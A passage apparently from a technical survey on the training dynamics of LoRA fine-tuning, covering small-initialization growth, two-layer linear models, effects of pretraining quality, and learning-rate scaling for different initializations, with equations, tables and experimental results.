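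When many solutions fit the data perfectly, growth from a small start can also determine which one training finds. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, studied the recovery of a low-rank symmetric matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. Their model has more columns than it needs, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and most are far from the right one. They prove that gradient descent first behaves like power iteration, a standard method that finds a matrix's strongest directions by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. It then moves away from nearby saddles and approaches the low-rank solution.

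Their bound on the error is proportional to the starting scale to the power 21/16, while the number of steps grows only logarithmically as the scale shrinks. A start 100 times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of about 420. Kim and colleagues relied on weight decay to favor low-rank solutions, but here the small start is enough. The proof requires measurements that nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and no one has shown that fine-tuning data have this property.

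### The size of the usual start

Whether LoRA normally starts near zero in this sense depends on the lengths of A's rows as well as the size of its individual entries. A common choice draws the entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes ε about 0.009 for n = 4096. But each row has n entries, so its squared length is about nε² = 1/3 at any layer width.

This matters because the exact equation for B is dB/dt = DAᵀ − BAAᵀ. The early solution ignores the second term, which pulls B back towards zero at the rate nε². Including it while A is still close to A₀ changes the growth rate of a direction from δ to

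½(√((nε²)² + 4δ²) − nε²).

With nε² = 1/3, a direction with δ = 1 grows at a rate of 0.85, close to the scalar model's prediction. One with δ = 0.1 grows at 0.028, less than a third of the predicted rate. For such a weak direction, B first settles near the best value for the random A₀, which captures only about r/n of the required change. The rest is learned only once A turns towards that direction. The usual start therefore counts as near zero only for strong changes, at least under this squared loss with s = 1.

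Measurements on BERT also suggest that the two factors do not always grow together. When Balzano and colleagues fine-tuned it at rank 8 on a sentence-similarity task, the size of one factor hardly changed while that of the other changed rapidly. Overall size can miss important changes, though, because A can gain one important direction without becoming much larger.

### Fine-tuning a two-layer linear network

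Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, add the pretrained weights to this picture. Their network has two linear layers and computes W₂W₁x. The pretraining task is to make W₂W₁ equal to a matrix Y, and the new task is to match Y + ΔY. LoRA adapts both layers, so the loss is

½‖Y + ΔY − (W₂ + B₂A₂)(W₁ + B₁A₁)‖².

Both layers use the standard start, with Gaussian entries in the A's. This is harder than factorising one matrix, because the update changes the output by

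W₂B₁A₁ + B₂A₂W₁ + B₂A₂B₁A₁,

in which the frozen weights multiply the trained ones and the last term contains four trained factors.

Xu and colleagues assume that pretraining solved its task exactly and left the two layers aligned, so that the output directions of W₁ are the input directions of W₂. They also assume that ΔY has the same singular vectors as Y, so the new task strengthens or weakens existing directions without creating new ones. In the main theorem, ΔY is the rank-one matrix δuvᵀ. Let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths of W₁ and W₂ along the path from v to u, and let g be the hidden-layer direction this path passes through.

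The first layer's full gradient is then −δw₂gvᵀ and the second layer's is −δw₁ugᵀ. Each layer follows the near-zero equations at its own rate, δw₂ for the first and δw₁ for the second, so the frozen weights of one layer determine how fast LoRA learns in the other. If w₂ is larger than w₁, the first layer's update grows faster.

In the first phase, which Xu and colleagues call alignment, the matrix Z₁ formed by stacking B₁ on A₁ᵀ turns towards the direction formed by stacking g on v. With ρ = w₁/w₂ < 1, they prove that the squared cosine of the angle between this direction and the top left singular vector of Z₁ reaches at least

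1 − c₄ε^((1+ρ)/(3+ρ)).

Meanwhile, the ratio of the first layer's squared size to the second's grows to at least c₅ε^(−4(1−ρ)/(5−ρ)). Here and below, the c's are constants that do not depend on ε.

Because the second layer's update is now comparatively small, the loss is close to ½‖ΔY − W₂B₁A₁‖², an ordinary factorisation problem. In this second phase, local convergence, the loss satisfies

L(t) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − ρ)δw₂(t − T₁)/32) L(T₁) + 2ε^(c₃),

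where T₁ is the end of the alignment phase. The two phases together take time

T = [c₁ log(1/ε) + c₂ log(L(0)/ε)] / (δw₂),

and the loss at that time is at most 2ε^(c₃). The theorem holds for any LoRA rank, provided that ε is small enough.

The second term in the bound on L(t) comes from imperfect alignment. During the first phase, the part of A₁ along v grows exponentially, while the other parts stay close to their random starting values of size ε. The part along v has to reach a size that depends on the task and not on ε. With a smaller ε, it therefore has to grow more, so the alignment phase lasts longer and the other parts are smaller relative to it when the phase ends. Once B₁ has grown, it multiplies those other parts too, which adds unwanted changes to the weights.

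If the near-zero equations were exact, the misaligned share of the squared length would shrink in proportion to ε², but the proved bound on misalignment shrinks more slowly, with an exponent between 1/3 and 1/2. A start 100 times smaller therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 5 to 10. Xu and colleagues do not give a numerical value for c₃, so the theorem does not quantify how much the loss improves.

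The theorem also gives an upper bound on the loss at time T, but it doesn't prove that the loss stops falling then. In the simpler problem of matching D with r = 1, the random leftovers in A shrink at the rate b² once b has grown, so gradient flow would eventually remove the error. Part of the advantage of a small start may therefore be that the loss is lower at a given time, not that it converges to a lower value.

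A more serious gap is that the theorem excludes pretrained weights with w₁ = w₂, and its convergence rate tends to zero as w₁ and w₂ approach each other. One of Xu and colleagues' two justifications for their alignment assumption is pretraining by gradient flow from a balanced start, with W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Gradient flow preserves this equality, so this pretraining produces the excluded case w₁ = w₂.

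### A start that already points the right way

If misalignment causes the remaining error, an aligned start should remove that error. Xu and colleagues propose what they call a spectral start, in which both B's are still zero but the A's have the singular directions that ΔY requires, with small random strengths. The equations then separate into scalar problems that stay independent throughout training.

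This allows a theorem for changes of any rank up to r, in which the loss falls to any desired accuracy. The growth phase for direction i lasts for a time

2 log(δᵢ/(16z(0))) / ((3 + ρᵢ)δᵢw₂ᵢ),

where z(0) is the starting value of a² + b² for that direction in the first layer. The order of learning therefore depends on the product δᵢw₂ᵢ, not on δᵢ alone. If one direction needs a change of 5 and has a pretrained strength of 1, it grows more slowly than a direction that needs a change of 1 and has a pretrained strength of 10.

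The starting directions have to come from the new task, because the pretrained weights can be strongest in directions the task doesn't change. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with W₁ = W₂ = diag(10, 1) and r = 1. If LoRA starts in the first coordinate, where the weights are strongest, and the new task changes only the second, both gradients are zero and training never begins. A spectral start shows the benefit of alignment, but it requires the singular vectors of ΔY, which in this model is the answer training is meant to find. It isn't a practical method for a language model, because nobody knows that model's ΔY in advance.

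In the simulations, W₂ is 10 by 100, W₁ is 100 by 10, r = 4 and the change has strength 5. Across thirty runs at each of ε = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, a smaller ε gave a longer alignment phase, better alignment and a lower final loss. The spectral start reached the limit of machine precision at every ε. Both patterns held when ρ was about 0.91, 0.25 and 0.01. A change of the same size also took less time along the strongest direction of Y than along the weakest, as expected from the factor δw₂.

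Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied LoRA to the last layer only and trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, varying the standard deviation of A's initial entries from 1.0 down to 0.025. Smaller initial values gave lower losses on both training and evaluation images. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the pattern also held for ResNet and two other image networks, VGG and ViT, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

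The ResNet experiment is stronger evidence against large starts than for very small ones. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, so the usual uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 0.013, half the smallest value the experiment tested. The experiment also used the same learning rate for every start. A larger A gives B larger gradients, so some of the large starts might have done better with a lower rate.

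### What a low rank costs

Xu and colleagues' theorem for the standard start concerns a change of rank one, which any LoRA rank can represent. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* also uses gradient flow, but studies the case where the rank may be too low. It proves that updating A and B together or in turn leads to the same equations in the limit of small steps, then solves these equations for two losses, which give opposite answers about the effect of rank.

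The first loss is ½(trace(D − BA))², where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only one number has to come out right, so even rank one is enough for zero loss. Full fine-tuning from zero spreads the change evenly along the diagonal and ends at (trace(D)/n)I, which has full rank. LoRA ends at

trace(D)A₀ᵀA₀ / ‖A₀‖²,

with rank at most r. Here A never turns. It stays a multiple of A₀ throughout, because the full gradient is always a multiple of the identity matrix and so has no stronger direction for A to turn towards.

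Both methods solve this task perfectly, but their updates are very different. The expected squared distance between them, relative to the squared size of the full fine-tuning update, is

(n² + n − 2)/(nr + 2).

For n = 4096 and r = 16, this is about 256, so the distance between the updates is typically about 16 times the size of the full fine-tuning update. When a task has many solutions, a large difference from the full update is therefore not evidence of failure.

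The second loss is ½‖D − BA‖², which is zero only when every entry of BA matches D. From a spectral start, LoRA converges to the best rank-r approximation of D, so its accuracy depends on how fast the singular values of D fall. For the matrix D of Kang and colleagues, the remaining squared error is 12% of ‖D‖² at rank 2 and 3% at rank 3.

This second result depends partly on its starting point, which places A in the top r directions of D. If A started in any other r directions, the same scalar equations would hold and training would converge to those directions instead. The paper gives no closed-form solution for the standard start. A better reason to expect the top r directions in ordinary training is that wrong choices of direction are unstable, as Saxe and colleagues describe.

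### Other optimisers and larger steps

Every result so far relies on steps proportional to the gradient. Kang and colleagues instead analyse a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that sets all the singular values of each update to about one. In their model, the square root of every singular value of BA grows at nearly the same constant speed, so the directions with the smallest targets reach them first. The largest-first order therefore comes from gradient descent rather than from the product BA.

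Adam's early steps are close to the learning rate η in size, regardless of the gradient's size. In the scalar model, a and b would each grow by about η per step, so the product ba would reach its target δ after roughly √δ/η steps. The logarithmic delay would disappear, and a weak direction would reach its target before a strong one. But in a real weight matrix, Adam rescales individual entries, not singular directions, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

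Kang and colleagues compared the optimisers by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base and LLaMA-3.2-1B at rank 8. With Muon, the singular values of BA rose almost in parallel in every layer, whereas with AdamW the larger ones grew faster than the rest in only some matrices.

Step size matters even for plain gradient descent. Near the solution of the scalar problem, the curvature of the loss is about 2δ, so gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate η is below about 1/δ, where δ is the value for the strongest direction. For the singular values in the table, this means η < 1/8, and the weakest direction then takes at least 85 steps to get halfway. A larger learning rate would speed up the weak directions but make the strongest one unstable, and gradient flow cannot represent this instability.

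### Noise in the gradients

Real training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that linear networks still learn the largest directions first under this noise, but take longer to learn each one. Their formulas assume that the layers are balanced and aligned, which LoRA's standard start is not, but their experiments gave similar results without these assumptions.

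In language models, the effect of noise seems to depend on the training method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight Llama and Qwen models with Adam at r = 16 on school-level mathematics problems. They tracked the effective rank of the update,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. It is 1 if a single direction dominates and 16 if all the directions are equally strong.

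If the update grows from near zero, its effective rank should first fall as the strongest directions pull ahead, then rise as weaker ones catch up. Supervised training followed roughly this course at learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005, with the rise beginning after about 25 steps. Models that benefited from supervised training also reached their best accuracy in this range. At 0.000005 the effective rank only fell, perhaps because the weaker directions had too little time to emerge. But it also fell at 0.005, where a lack of time is a less plausible explanation.

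Reinforcement learning reduced the effective rank at every learning rate. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to the step in their reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same prompt. When they added only this step to training on the model's own correct answers, the effective rank again fell at every learning rate. In their explanation, fitting the data concentrates the update in a few directions, gradient noise spreads it out, and subtracting the average favours concentration. If so, the number of directions LoRA uses depends on the form of the training signal as well as on the change the task needs.

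### Depth and nonlinearity

Depth can make the escape from a small start much slower. Suppose three equal factors, each starting at c, must multiply to δ. Near zero, each factor grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the escape takes about 1/(δc). A start 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long, instead of adding a constant delay. LoRA mostly avoids this problem, even in deep networks, because the frozen weights in the other layers are not small. In the model of Xu and colleagues, W₂B₁A₁ contains only two small factors, and it dominates the term with four small factors.

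The stepwise pattern also appears in deeper linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) derives the same equations for a deep matrix-recovery problem as for a simple model that learns its components one at a time. Balzano and colleagues describe a related theorem about deep linear networks trained without a rank limit. If the target has rank k and every layer starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix, gradient descent turns at most 2k singular directions in each layer, while the others keep their directions and share a single singular value. Training in this setting therefore tends to produce low-rank changes on its own, and a limit at or above that rank would do little harm.

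Balzano and colleagues acknowledge that no complete theory of this kind exists for nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with tanh units, which flatten large values, and found learning curves like those of the linear model, though they expected the resemblance to depend on the problem. In the nonlinear model of *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, early adaptation is slow for a similar reason. The signal must first build up through the factor that starts at zero.

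But the full gradient of a nonlinear network generally changes as the update grows, so the directions that grow fastest at the start may not be the ones eventually needed for the task. Xu and colleagues saw a sign of this in their image networks, where the singular directions of A and B turned towards those of the first full gradient early in training, but the alignment stopped improving once the factors had moved away from zero.

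## How the quality of pretraining affects low-rank fine-tuning

How fast a low-rank update grows also depends on how much of the new task the pretrained weights already solve. A better pretrained network starts with smaller errors, but these can also weaken LoRA's gradient. Results from solvable models differ on whether better pretraining always helps.

### Learning from a known network

These models use the teacher-student method, in which a teacher network with known weights labels random inputs and a student network learns from the labels. Theorists can then measure how close the student gets to the right weights, which nobody can do for a language model.

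The calculation is simplest when the entries of the input x are independent standard Gaussians. Suppose the teacher computes φ(w⋆·x) and the student computes φ(w·x), where φ is a fixed activation function. Then w⋆·x and w·x are jointly Gaussian, with variances ‖w⋆‖² and ‖w‖² and covariance w⋆·w. The expected loss depends on the student only through ‖w‖ and w⋆·w, so these two numbers are enough to follow training even if w has thousands of entries.

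The drawback is that Gaussian inputs have none of the structure of text or images. The student can also usually match the teacher exactly or nearly exactly, so the method assumes that a good low-rank update exists and is used to study how training finds it.

### A change as large as the pretrained weights

Dayi and Chen study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs. It computes Σλᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is the activation function and the wᵢ are the rows of W₀, each of length one. The teacher has the same output weights λᵢ, but its hidden weights are

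W₀ + s b⋆a⋆ᵀ,

where a⋆ and b⋆ also have length one. Every neuron's weights shift along the same input direction a⋆, and the entries of b⋆, which are randomly 1/√m or −1/√m, set the sign of each shift. The student has weights W₀ + s baᵀ with the same s.

When s is small, training is in the linearised regime. When s is very large, the pretrained weights hardly matter and the student has to learn a⋆ from scratch. The main theorem takes s to be a small constant times √m. Since W₀ also has size √m, the size of the update is a fixed fraction of the size of W₀, and the linear approximation fails. In simulations with 50 neurons and 2,000 inputs, a linearised network could not reach a low loss at this scale.

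Training changes only a. The vector b keeps random signs throughout, so about half of the neurons shift the wrong way. Let q be the cosine of the angle between a and a⋆. If a⋆ is perpendicular to all the rows of W₀, then on average q follows

dq/dt = h(q)(1 − q²).

When the rows are also perpendicular to each other and σ is a function such as ReLU, the starting rate h(0) is roughly proportional to (Σλᵢb⋆ᵢ)(Σλᵢbᵢ). Both sums have random signs, so their product is rarely close to zero, even though the wrong signs in b weaken the signal. Dayi and Chen prove that h then keeps its sign and at least half its starting strength, so a continues to turn until it lines up with a⋆ or −a⋆.

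Up to logarithmic factors, the squared cosine reaches 1 − τ within

nm⁴/τ⁴

steps, each of which uses one new example. A second theorem allows the rows of W₀ to have almost any angles between them but reduces the update to s = 1, and the bound becomes nm³/τ⁴. Both theorems hold with high probability over the examples and signs, provided that the starting a leans slightly to the correct side, as about half of all random starts do.

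These bounds are far too large to predict how long a run will take. With 50 neurons, 2,000 inputs and τ = 0.1, the first is about 10¹⁴ steps. They are useful because they show that the number of steps grows only in proportion to n, whatever the activation function. By contrast, learning a single neuron from scratch with the activation z³ − 3z takes on the order of n² steps, because the signal almost vanishes while a is nearly perpendicular to a⋆.

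Pretrained weights remove this obstacle. If p is the input a neuron receives through its pretrained weights and t is what the update adds, then (p + t)³ contains the term 3p²t. This term is linear in t, so gradient descent has a signal from the beginning.

LoRA trains both factors, but b stays fixed in these theorems. The student also starts with an update of full size in a random direction, so it avoids the saddle near BA = 0 where LoRA normally begins. The wrong signs in b leave an error even after a has converged. Dayi and Chen show that a linear method can recover b⋆ once a is accurate. In their simulations, training both factors together gave similar curves and was roughly twice as fast. This suggests that the result extends to joint training, but they leave the proof to future work.

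The assumption that a⋆ is perpendicular to the pretrained weights is also restrictive, because it means pretraining contributed nothing along the direction the task needs. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's pretrained weights act more strongly along LoRA's learned directions than along random ones. Simulations with ReLU gave similar curves when a⋆ partly overlapped with the pretrained weights.

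### When better pretraining slows LoRA down

Nwemadji and colleagues assume the reverse, that the pretrained weights already point in the right direction and are only too short. Their teacher computes φ(w⋆·x), where w⋆ has length one. This is a single-index model because the output depends on only one direction of the input. The pretrained weights are μw⋆, with μ between 0 and 1, and LoRA adds ba, where b is a number and a is a vector of length one. The best solution is a = w⋆ and b = 1 − μ. They train with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, so slower training also needs more data.

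Take the linear case, φ(z) = z, and let q be the cosine between a and w⋆. The expected squared error is

(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)bq + b²,

and with small steps, training on half this error follows

db/dt = (1 − μ)q − b and dq/dt = (1 − μ)b(1 − q²).

Both b and q start at about 1/√n, so the initial error is close to (1 − μ)² and better pretraining helps at first. But 1 − μ also multiplies the terms that make b and q grow, just as the required change δ did in the scalar model of growth from a small start. The growth rate is

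g = ½(√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1),

and leaving the starting region takes a time of about ln(n)/(2g). For n = 1,000 this gives:

| μ | Initial squared error | Growth rate g | Time to leave the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.530 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.207 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 349 |

Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the initial error 81 times smaller but the escape about 53 times slower, so the weaker model soon overtakes the stronger one. Under these equations, if b and q both start at 1/√n, the error of the model with μ = 0.1 falls below 0.01 after about 10 units of time. The model with μ = 0.9 has removed only about 6% of its initial error after 200 units. Both errors eventually go to zero, so pretraining changes only how long this takes.

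The delay comes from training the product ba. Full fine-tuning of the same linear model would reduce the squared error as (1 − μ)²e^(−2t), and the better pretrained model would always stay ahead. The factor of 53 also depends on fixing the length of a at one. If A had the usual starting size, with rows of squared length 1/3, the two growth rates would differ by a factor of about 27. For a very small start, the factor would be 9.

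Nwemadji and colleagues derive the escape time for general activation functions. It again tends to infinity as μ approaches 1 for ReLU, the sigmoid and erf (another S-shaped function), although for ReLU it first falls slightly until μ reaches about 0.2. For z³ − 3z, their formula also gives an infinite escape time near μ = 0.32, where the benefit of turning a towards w⋆ exactly cancels the harm of making the neuron's input larger. In a simulation at μ = 0.325 with n = 1,000, q was still only about 0.04 after 250,000 steps, close to a typical random starting value. Training first on squared labels and then on the original ones got past this point.

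The effect of μ also depends on the loss. With squared labels, the linear and erf models escape faster when μ is larger, which reverses the original result. With the loss 1 − ŷy, where y is the label and ŷ the prediction, μ has no effect on the linear model's training. The slowdown therefore depends on a gradient that shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, also has such a gradient, but the theory does not cover cross-entropy.

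A higher rank may not shorten the escape time. In an extension to a network with several neurons, the escape time depended mainly on the pretrained weights, while the rank mainly affected the final loss. With linear activations, the escape time did not depend on the rank.

Nwemadji and colleagues tested whether the effect appears outside the model by saving small vision transformers at several points in pretraining and adapting each with LoRA for 100 epochs. One group was pretrained on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and adapted to pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The other was pretrained on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and adapted to house numbers (SVHN). Higher checkpoint numbers mean longer pretraining, and accuracies are in percent.

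| Tasks | Checkpoint | Accuracy on old task | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to clothing | 2 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Letters to clothing | 5 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Letters to clothing | 100 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| Objects to house numbers | 50 | 73.1 | 40.3 |
| Objects to house numbers | 100 | 75.3 | 37.5 |
| Objects to house numbers | 200 | 76.0 | 35.6 |

In both groups, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the old task did worst on the new one. The theory may not explain this result, because it concerns pretraining that brings the weights closer to what the new task needs, and long training on letters may make a network less suitable for the clothing task. Every run froze the pretrained weights, so the experiment cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have avoided the problem.

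A third experiment is closer to the theory because the new task used the same letters, rotated by 25 degrees and with added noise. The effect was stronger there. Networks from late checkpoints adapted much more slowly and were still less accurate at the end.

### Pretraining errors as noise

The single-index model assumes an unlimited supply of new examples. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study fine-tuning with limited data. Their network is a single attention layer that takes sequences of T vectors as input, each with n entries. Queries and keys share their weights, so a symmetric n by n matrix determines how strongly each position attends to the others.

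In pretraining, the teacher's matrix is S⋆, and the student learns an estimate Ŝ of it from order n² sequences. In fine-tuning, the teacher's matrix becomes S⋆ + w⋆w⋆ᵀ. The student keeps Ŝ fixed and learns a rank-one update wwᵀ, which uses the same vector w for both factors, from order n sequences. In each stage, the number of sequences is of the same order as the number of unknowns, since S⋆ has order n² entries and w⋆ has n.

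As n grows, a few numbers determine the test error and the cosine between w and w⋆. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics that mathematicians have proved correct for similar models but only conjectured to be correct for this one. Simulations agree closely with the predictions.

If the attention is linear, with division by T in place of softmax, the quality of pretraining enters fine-tuning through a single number. The errors in Ŝ act like Gaussian noise in the attention scores, with variance

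v = Δ/2 + ‖Ŝ − S⋆‖²/n²,

where Δ is the strength of the noise already in the data. They act like noise because order n examples contain too little information to correct order n² entries, and one direction w has almost no overlap with the error matrix.

The best pretraining therefore brings Ŝ closest to S⋆. In the linear case, the pretraining test error is a constant multiple of v, so the model with the lowest pretraining test error is also the best to adapt. A lower v reduced the fine-tuning error in every case Duranthon and colleagues examined. These cases included softmax attention, where v captures most but not all of the effect of pretraining.

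Some of this noise is easy to remove. Multiplying Ŝ by the best constant lowers v to

Δ/2 + (1 − c²)‖S⋆‖²/n²,

where c is the cosine between Ŝ and S⋆, treated as long lists of numbers. An error in the overall scale of the pretrained matrix thus costs one extra parameter to correct, while an error in its direction remains. Choosing which examples to label can achieve almost the same reduction. From a large pool of unlabelled sequences, one picks those on which the pretrained attention is closest to uniform.

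The rule changes if the fine-tuning sequences come from the pretraining set. A model pretrained with little weight decay memorises its training sequences, including their noise. Its attention scores are therefore nearly right on those sequences even if Ŝ is far from S⋆. With linear attention, v falls by a factor of (1 + 4V/T²)², where V measures how flat the pretraining loss is around its minimum. For T = 2 and V = 1, the noise is a quarter as large.

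With less noise, LoRA more accurately recovers w⋆, the direction that defines the new task, but Ŝ still makes large errors on new sequences. In an example with softmax attention, a weight decay strength of about 0.3 in pretraining gave the lowest test error, while a strength near zero gave the most accurate w. Selecting the model with the lowest test error would therefore give a poorer estimate of w⋆.

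This theory describes the weights that minimise the loss with weight decay, but not how training reaches them. In most simulations, the optimiser reached the predicted minimum from a random start. In one set, with high noise and weak weight decay, it usually failed to converge, so Duranthon and colleagues started it at w⋆ instead. Even in this model, training from an ordinary start can therefore miss a good solution.

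### Why the models disagree

Better pretraining has a different effect in each of the three models. In the attention model, LoRA always has to learn the same change, w⋆w⋆ᵀ, and a better Ŝ only removes errors that obscure it. In the single-index model, better pretraining shrinks the change itself to (1 − μ)w⋆, which also weakens the gradient. In Dayi and Chen's model, pretraining cannot shrink the change, because a⋆ is perpendicular to the pretrained weights, but it makes a⋆ easier to detect. When they increased s in simulations with z³ − 3z, so that the pretrained weights mattered less, training stayed near its starting point for longer.

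The assumptions about data and time also differ. Nwemadji and colleagues assume unlimited new examples and study how long training takes, while Duranthon and colleagues assume limited examples and study how good the solution is once an optimiser has found it. Both results can hold for the same network, because better pretraining can improve the solution available from a small dataset and still make that solution slower to reach.

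The slowdown is also small unless pretraining has already removed most of the error. In the linear single-index model, raising μ from 0 to 0.1 lengthens the escape time by only about 17%, and raising it to 0.5 roughly triples the escape time. The delays are longest when little error remains. If LoRA also learns the largest changes first on real tasks, it would start with what the model had not learned in pretraining and only later refine what the model already had nearly right.

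## Which matrix starts at zero and how large a learning rate it allows

LoRA's training speed also depends on the learning rate, and a rate that is too high makes the network's outputs diverge. Hayou and colleagues show that in wide layers, the standard start (A random, B zero) and the reversed start (B random, A zero) allow very different learning rates, even though BA is zero in both. This is because A sums over n inputs and B over only r.

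### Counting powers of the width

The analysis describes how each quantity in a layer with n inputs and n outputs scales with n while the rank and the number of training steps stay fixed. Only the power of n matters. When two quantities are multiplied, their exponents add, and when they are added, the sum has the larger exponent. The size of a sum of n terms also depends on their signs. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is about √n times the size of one term. If the signs are all the same, the sum is about n times that size.

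Let Z be the layer's input, with entries of size about one. In the standard start the entries of A have size about 1/√n and random signs, so the entries of AZ also have size about one. Now suppose that training uses a simplified Adam, which moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. For a single training example, A's gradient is a column times the row Zᵀ. Within each row of A, the signs of the steps therefore match the signs of Z, or are all opposite to them. The n terms no longer cancel, and one step changes each entry of AZ by

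η(|Z₁| + … + |Zₙ|),

which is of order ηn. With n = 4096, η = 0.0001 and Gaussian inputs, this is about 0.33, so the changes outgrow A's random start within a few steps. Under plain gradient descent A hardly moves at first, because its gradient contains the small factor B, but Adam divides that factor out.

Each step also moves the entries of B by η. After a few steps from the standard start, B has size η and AZ has size max(1, ηn), so the output BAZ has size max(η, η²n). The output stays bounded as n grows only if η is at most of order n^(−1/2). At that rate, AZ grows like √n while B shrinks like 1/√n. Hayou and colleagues call this growth of AZ internal instability, since the layer's output stays bounded.

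In the reversed start, B's entries have size 1/√r, which does not depend on n. AZ again reaches order ηn, but B is no longer small enough to offset it, so η can be at most of order 1/n. Each step then changes B by only about 1/n, which is negligible next to its random starting values.

One step changes the output by

B·ΔA·Z + ΔB·A·Z + ΔB·ΔA·Z,

where ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the two matrices. The first term is what training A alone would contribute, and the second is what training B alone would contribute. Hayou and colleagues call learning efficient if both stay of order one.

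| | Standard start, η of order n^(−1/2) | Standard start, η of order 1/n | Reversed start, η of order 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AZ | √n | 1 | 1 |
| Size of B's entries | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 |
| Contribution of training A | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Contribution of training B | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

For n = 4096, the two maximum rates are 1/64 and 1/4096, a factor of 64 apart. Each must be multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on the network and the task, so these numbers can't be used directly as learning rates.

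Hayou and colleagues expect the best rate for the standard start to lie between the two scalings, as a compromise between faster learning and a moderate AZ. The cost is that the output then shrinks slowly with width. At η = n^(−0.7) it is of order n^(−0.4), or about 0.04 for n = 4096. (Their paper gives n^(−0.3), or 0.08, but its own formulas imply the smaller value.)

The theory assumes one training example and one trained layer. With a varied batch, the signs of the gradient agree only partly with any one input, so AZ should grow more slowly. Hayou and colleagues say their conclusions extend to batches under further assumptions. The theory also assumes a fixed number of steps. At a rate of 1/4096, B's entries could move by 1 after 4,096 steps in a consistent direction, so B may still learn something in a long run from the reversed start. Because the theory describes only the size of the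 changes, it does not predict how well the trained model generalises.

### Tests on synthetic data and language models

Hayou and colleagues first trained a small network on data from a teacher network whose weights contained a rank-20 update. The student used LoRA with r = 4, at widths from 128 to 8,192. From a width of about 512, the best learning rate was higher for the standard start than for the reversed one. At the largest widths, the best rate lay between the two theoretical scalings, as expected. AZ also grew with width under the standard start, but the training loss was still lower than under the reversed start.

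They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has width 1,024, at rank 8. On MultiNLI, the standard start reached 90.69% accuracy at its best learning rate, 0.00008, and the reversed start reached 89.47% at its best, 0.00001. The standard start's best rate was higher, as predicted, but only by a factor of 8, which is less than √1024 = 32. The true factor may be larger, because 0.00001 was the lowest rate they tried. If the reversed start would have done better at a lower rate, part of the accuracy gap comes from the limited search.

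On QNLI, both starts had the same best learning rate, but the standard start was more accurate. A higher learning rate cannot explain that advantage, although poor training of B might. Hayou and colleagues suggest that the model may be too narrow for the best rates to differ, or that the unknown constants differ between the two starts.

The results on larger models were also mixed. For TinyLlama on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the standard start worked best at a higher learning rate than the other start did, and it predicted the text better. For Llama-7b, on both a broad set of instructions and school mathematics, the best learning rate among those tested was the same for the two starts, and the standard start was slightly more accurate. Each of these comparisons used only two random seeds. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found the two starts about equally good, but Hayou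 and colleagues question whether those experiments tuned the learning rate for each start.

### Separate learning rates for A and B

Neither start is ideal in this theory, because one lets AZ grow and the other barely trains B. *LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proposes giving the two matrices different learning rates, η_A and η_B. For the training of each matrix to contribute at order one while the output stays at order one, the product η_A·η_B must be of order 1/n. If the rates are equal, each must be of order n^(−1/2), which makes AZ grow. If η_A is of order 1/n and η_B is of order one, then AZ, B and both contributions stay of order one from either start.

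The paper therefore classifies the standard start with equal learning rates as inefficient, whereas the later analysis of the two starts classifies it as efficient. They differ only in whether they treat the growth of AZ as acceptable. This growth looks fairly harmless at current widths, because the square root of a width of 4096 is only 64 and the number format in the RoBERTa experiments goes up to 65,504.

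The paper also proves a result for plain gradient descent on a rank-one model with a single output, whose two factors are a number b and a vector a. With equal learning rates, the two factors' contributions cannot both be of order one at any fixed step, however wide the layer is. But the delay can be short in practice. Suppose the output must change by 1, with n = 4096, ‖Z‖² = n, b = 0 and a·Z = 1 at the start. With both rates at 1/128, gradient descent completes 99% of the change in nine steps. With rates of 1/8192 for a and 1/2 for b, it takes three. The two factors grow exponentially, as in the scalar model of growth from a small start, so the delay increases only with the logarithm of n.

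In theory the ratio η_B/η_A should be proportional to n, but the constant of proportionality is unknown, so the theory can't tell us what ratio to use. *LoRA+* instead fixes a ratio and tunes one learning rate, which takes no more work than tuning ordinary LoRA. The ratios that worked were far below n. For RoBERTa they were about 16 from the reversed start and 4 to 8 from the standard start, and for Llama they were 2 to 4.

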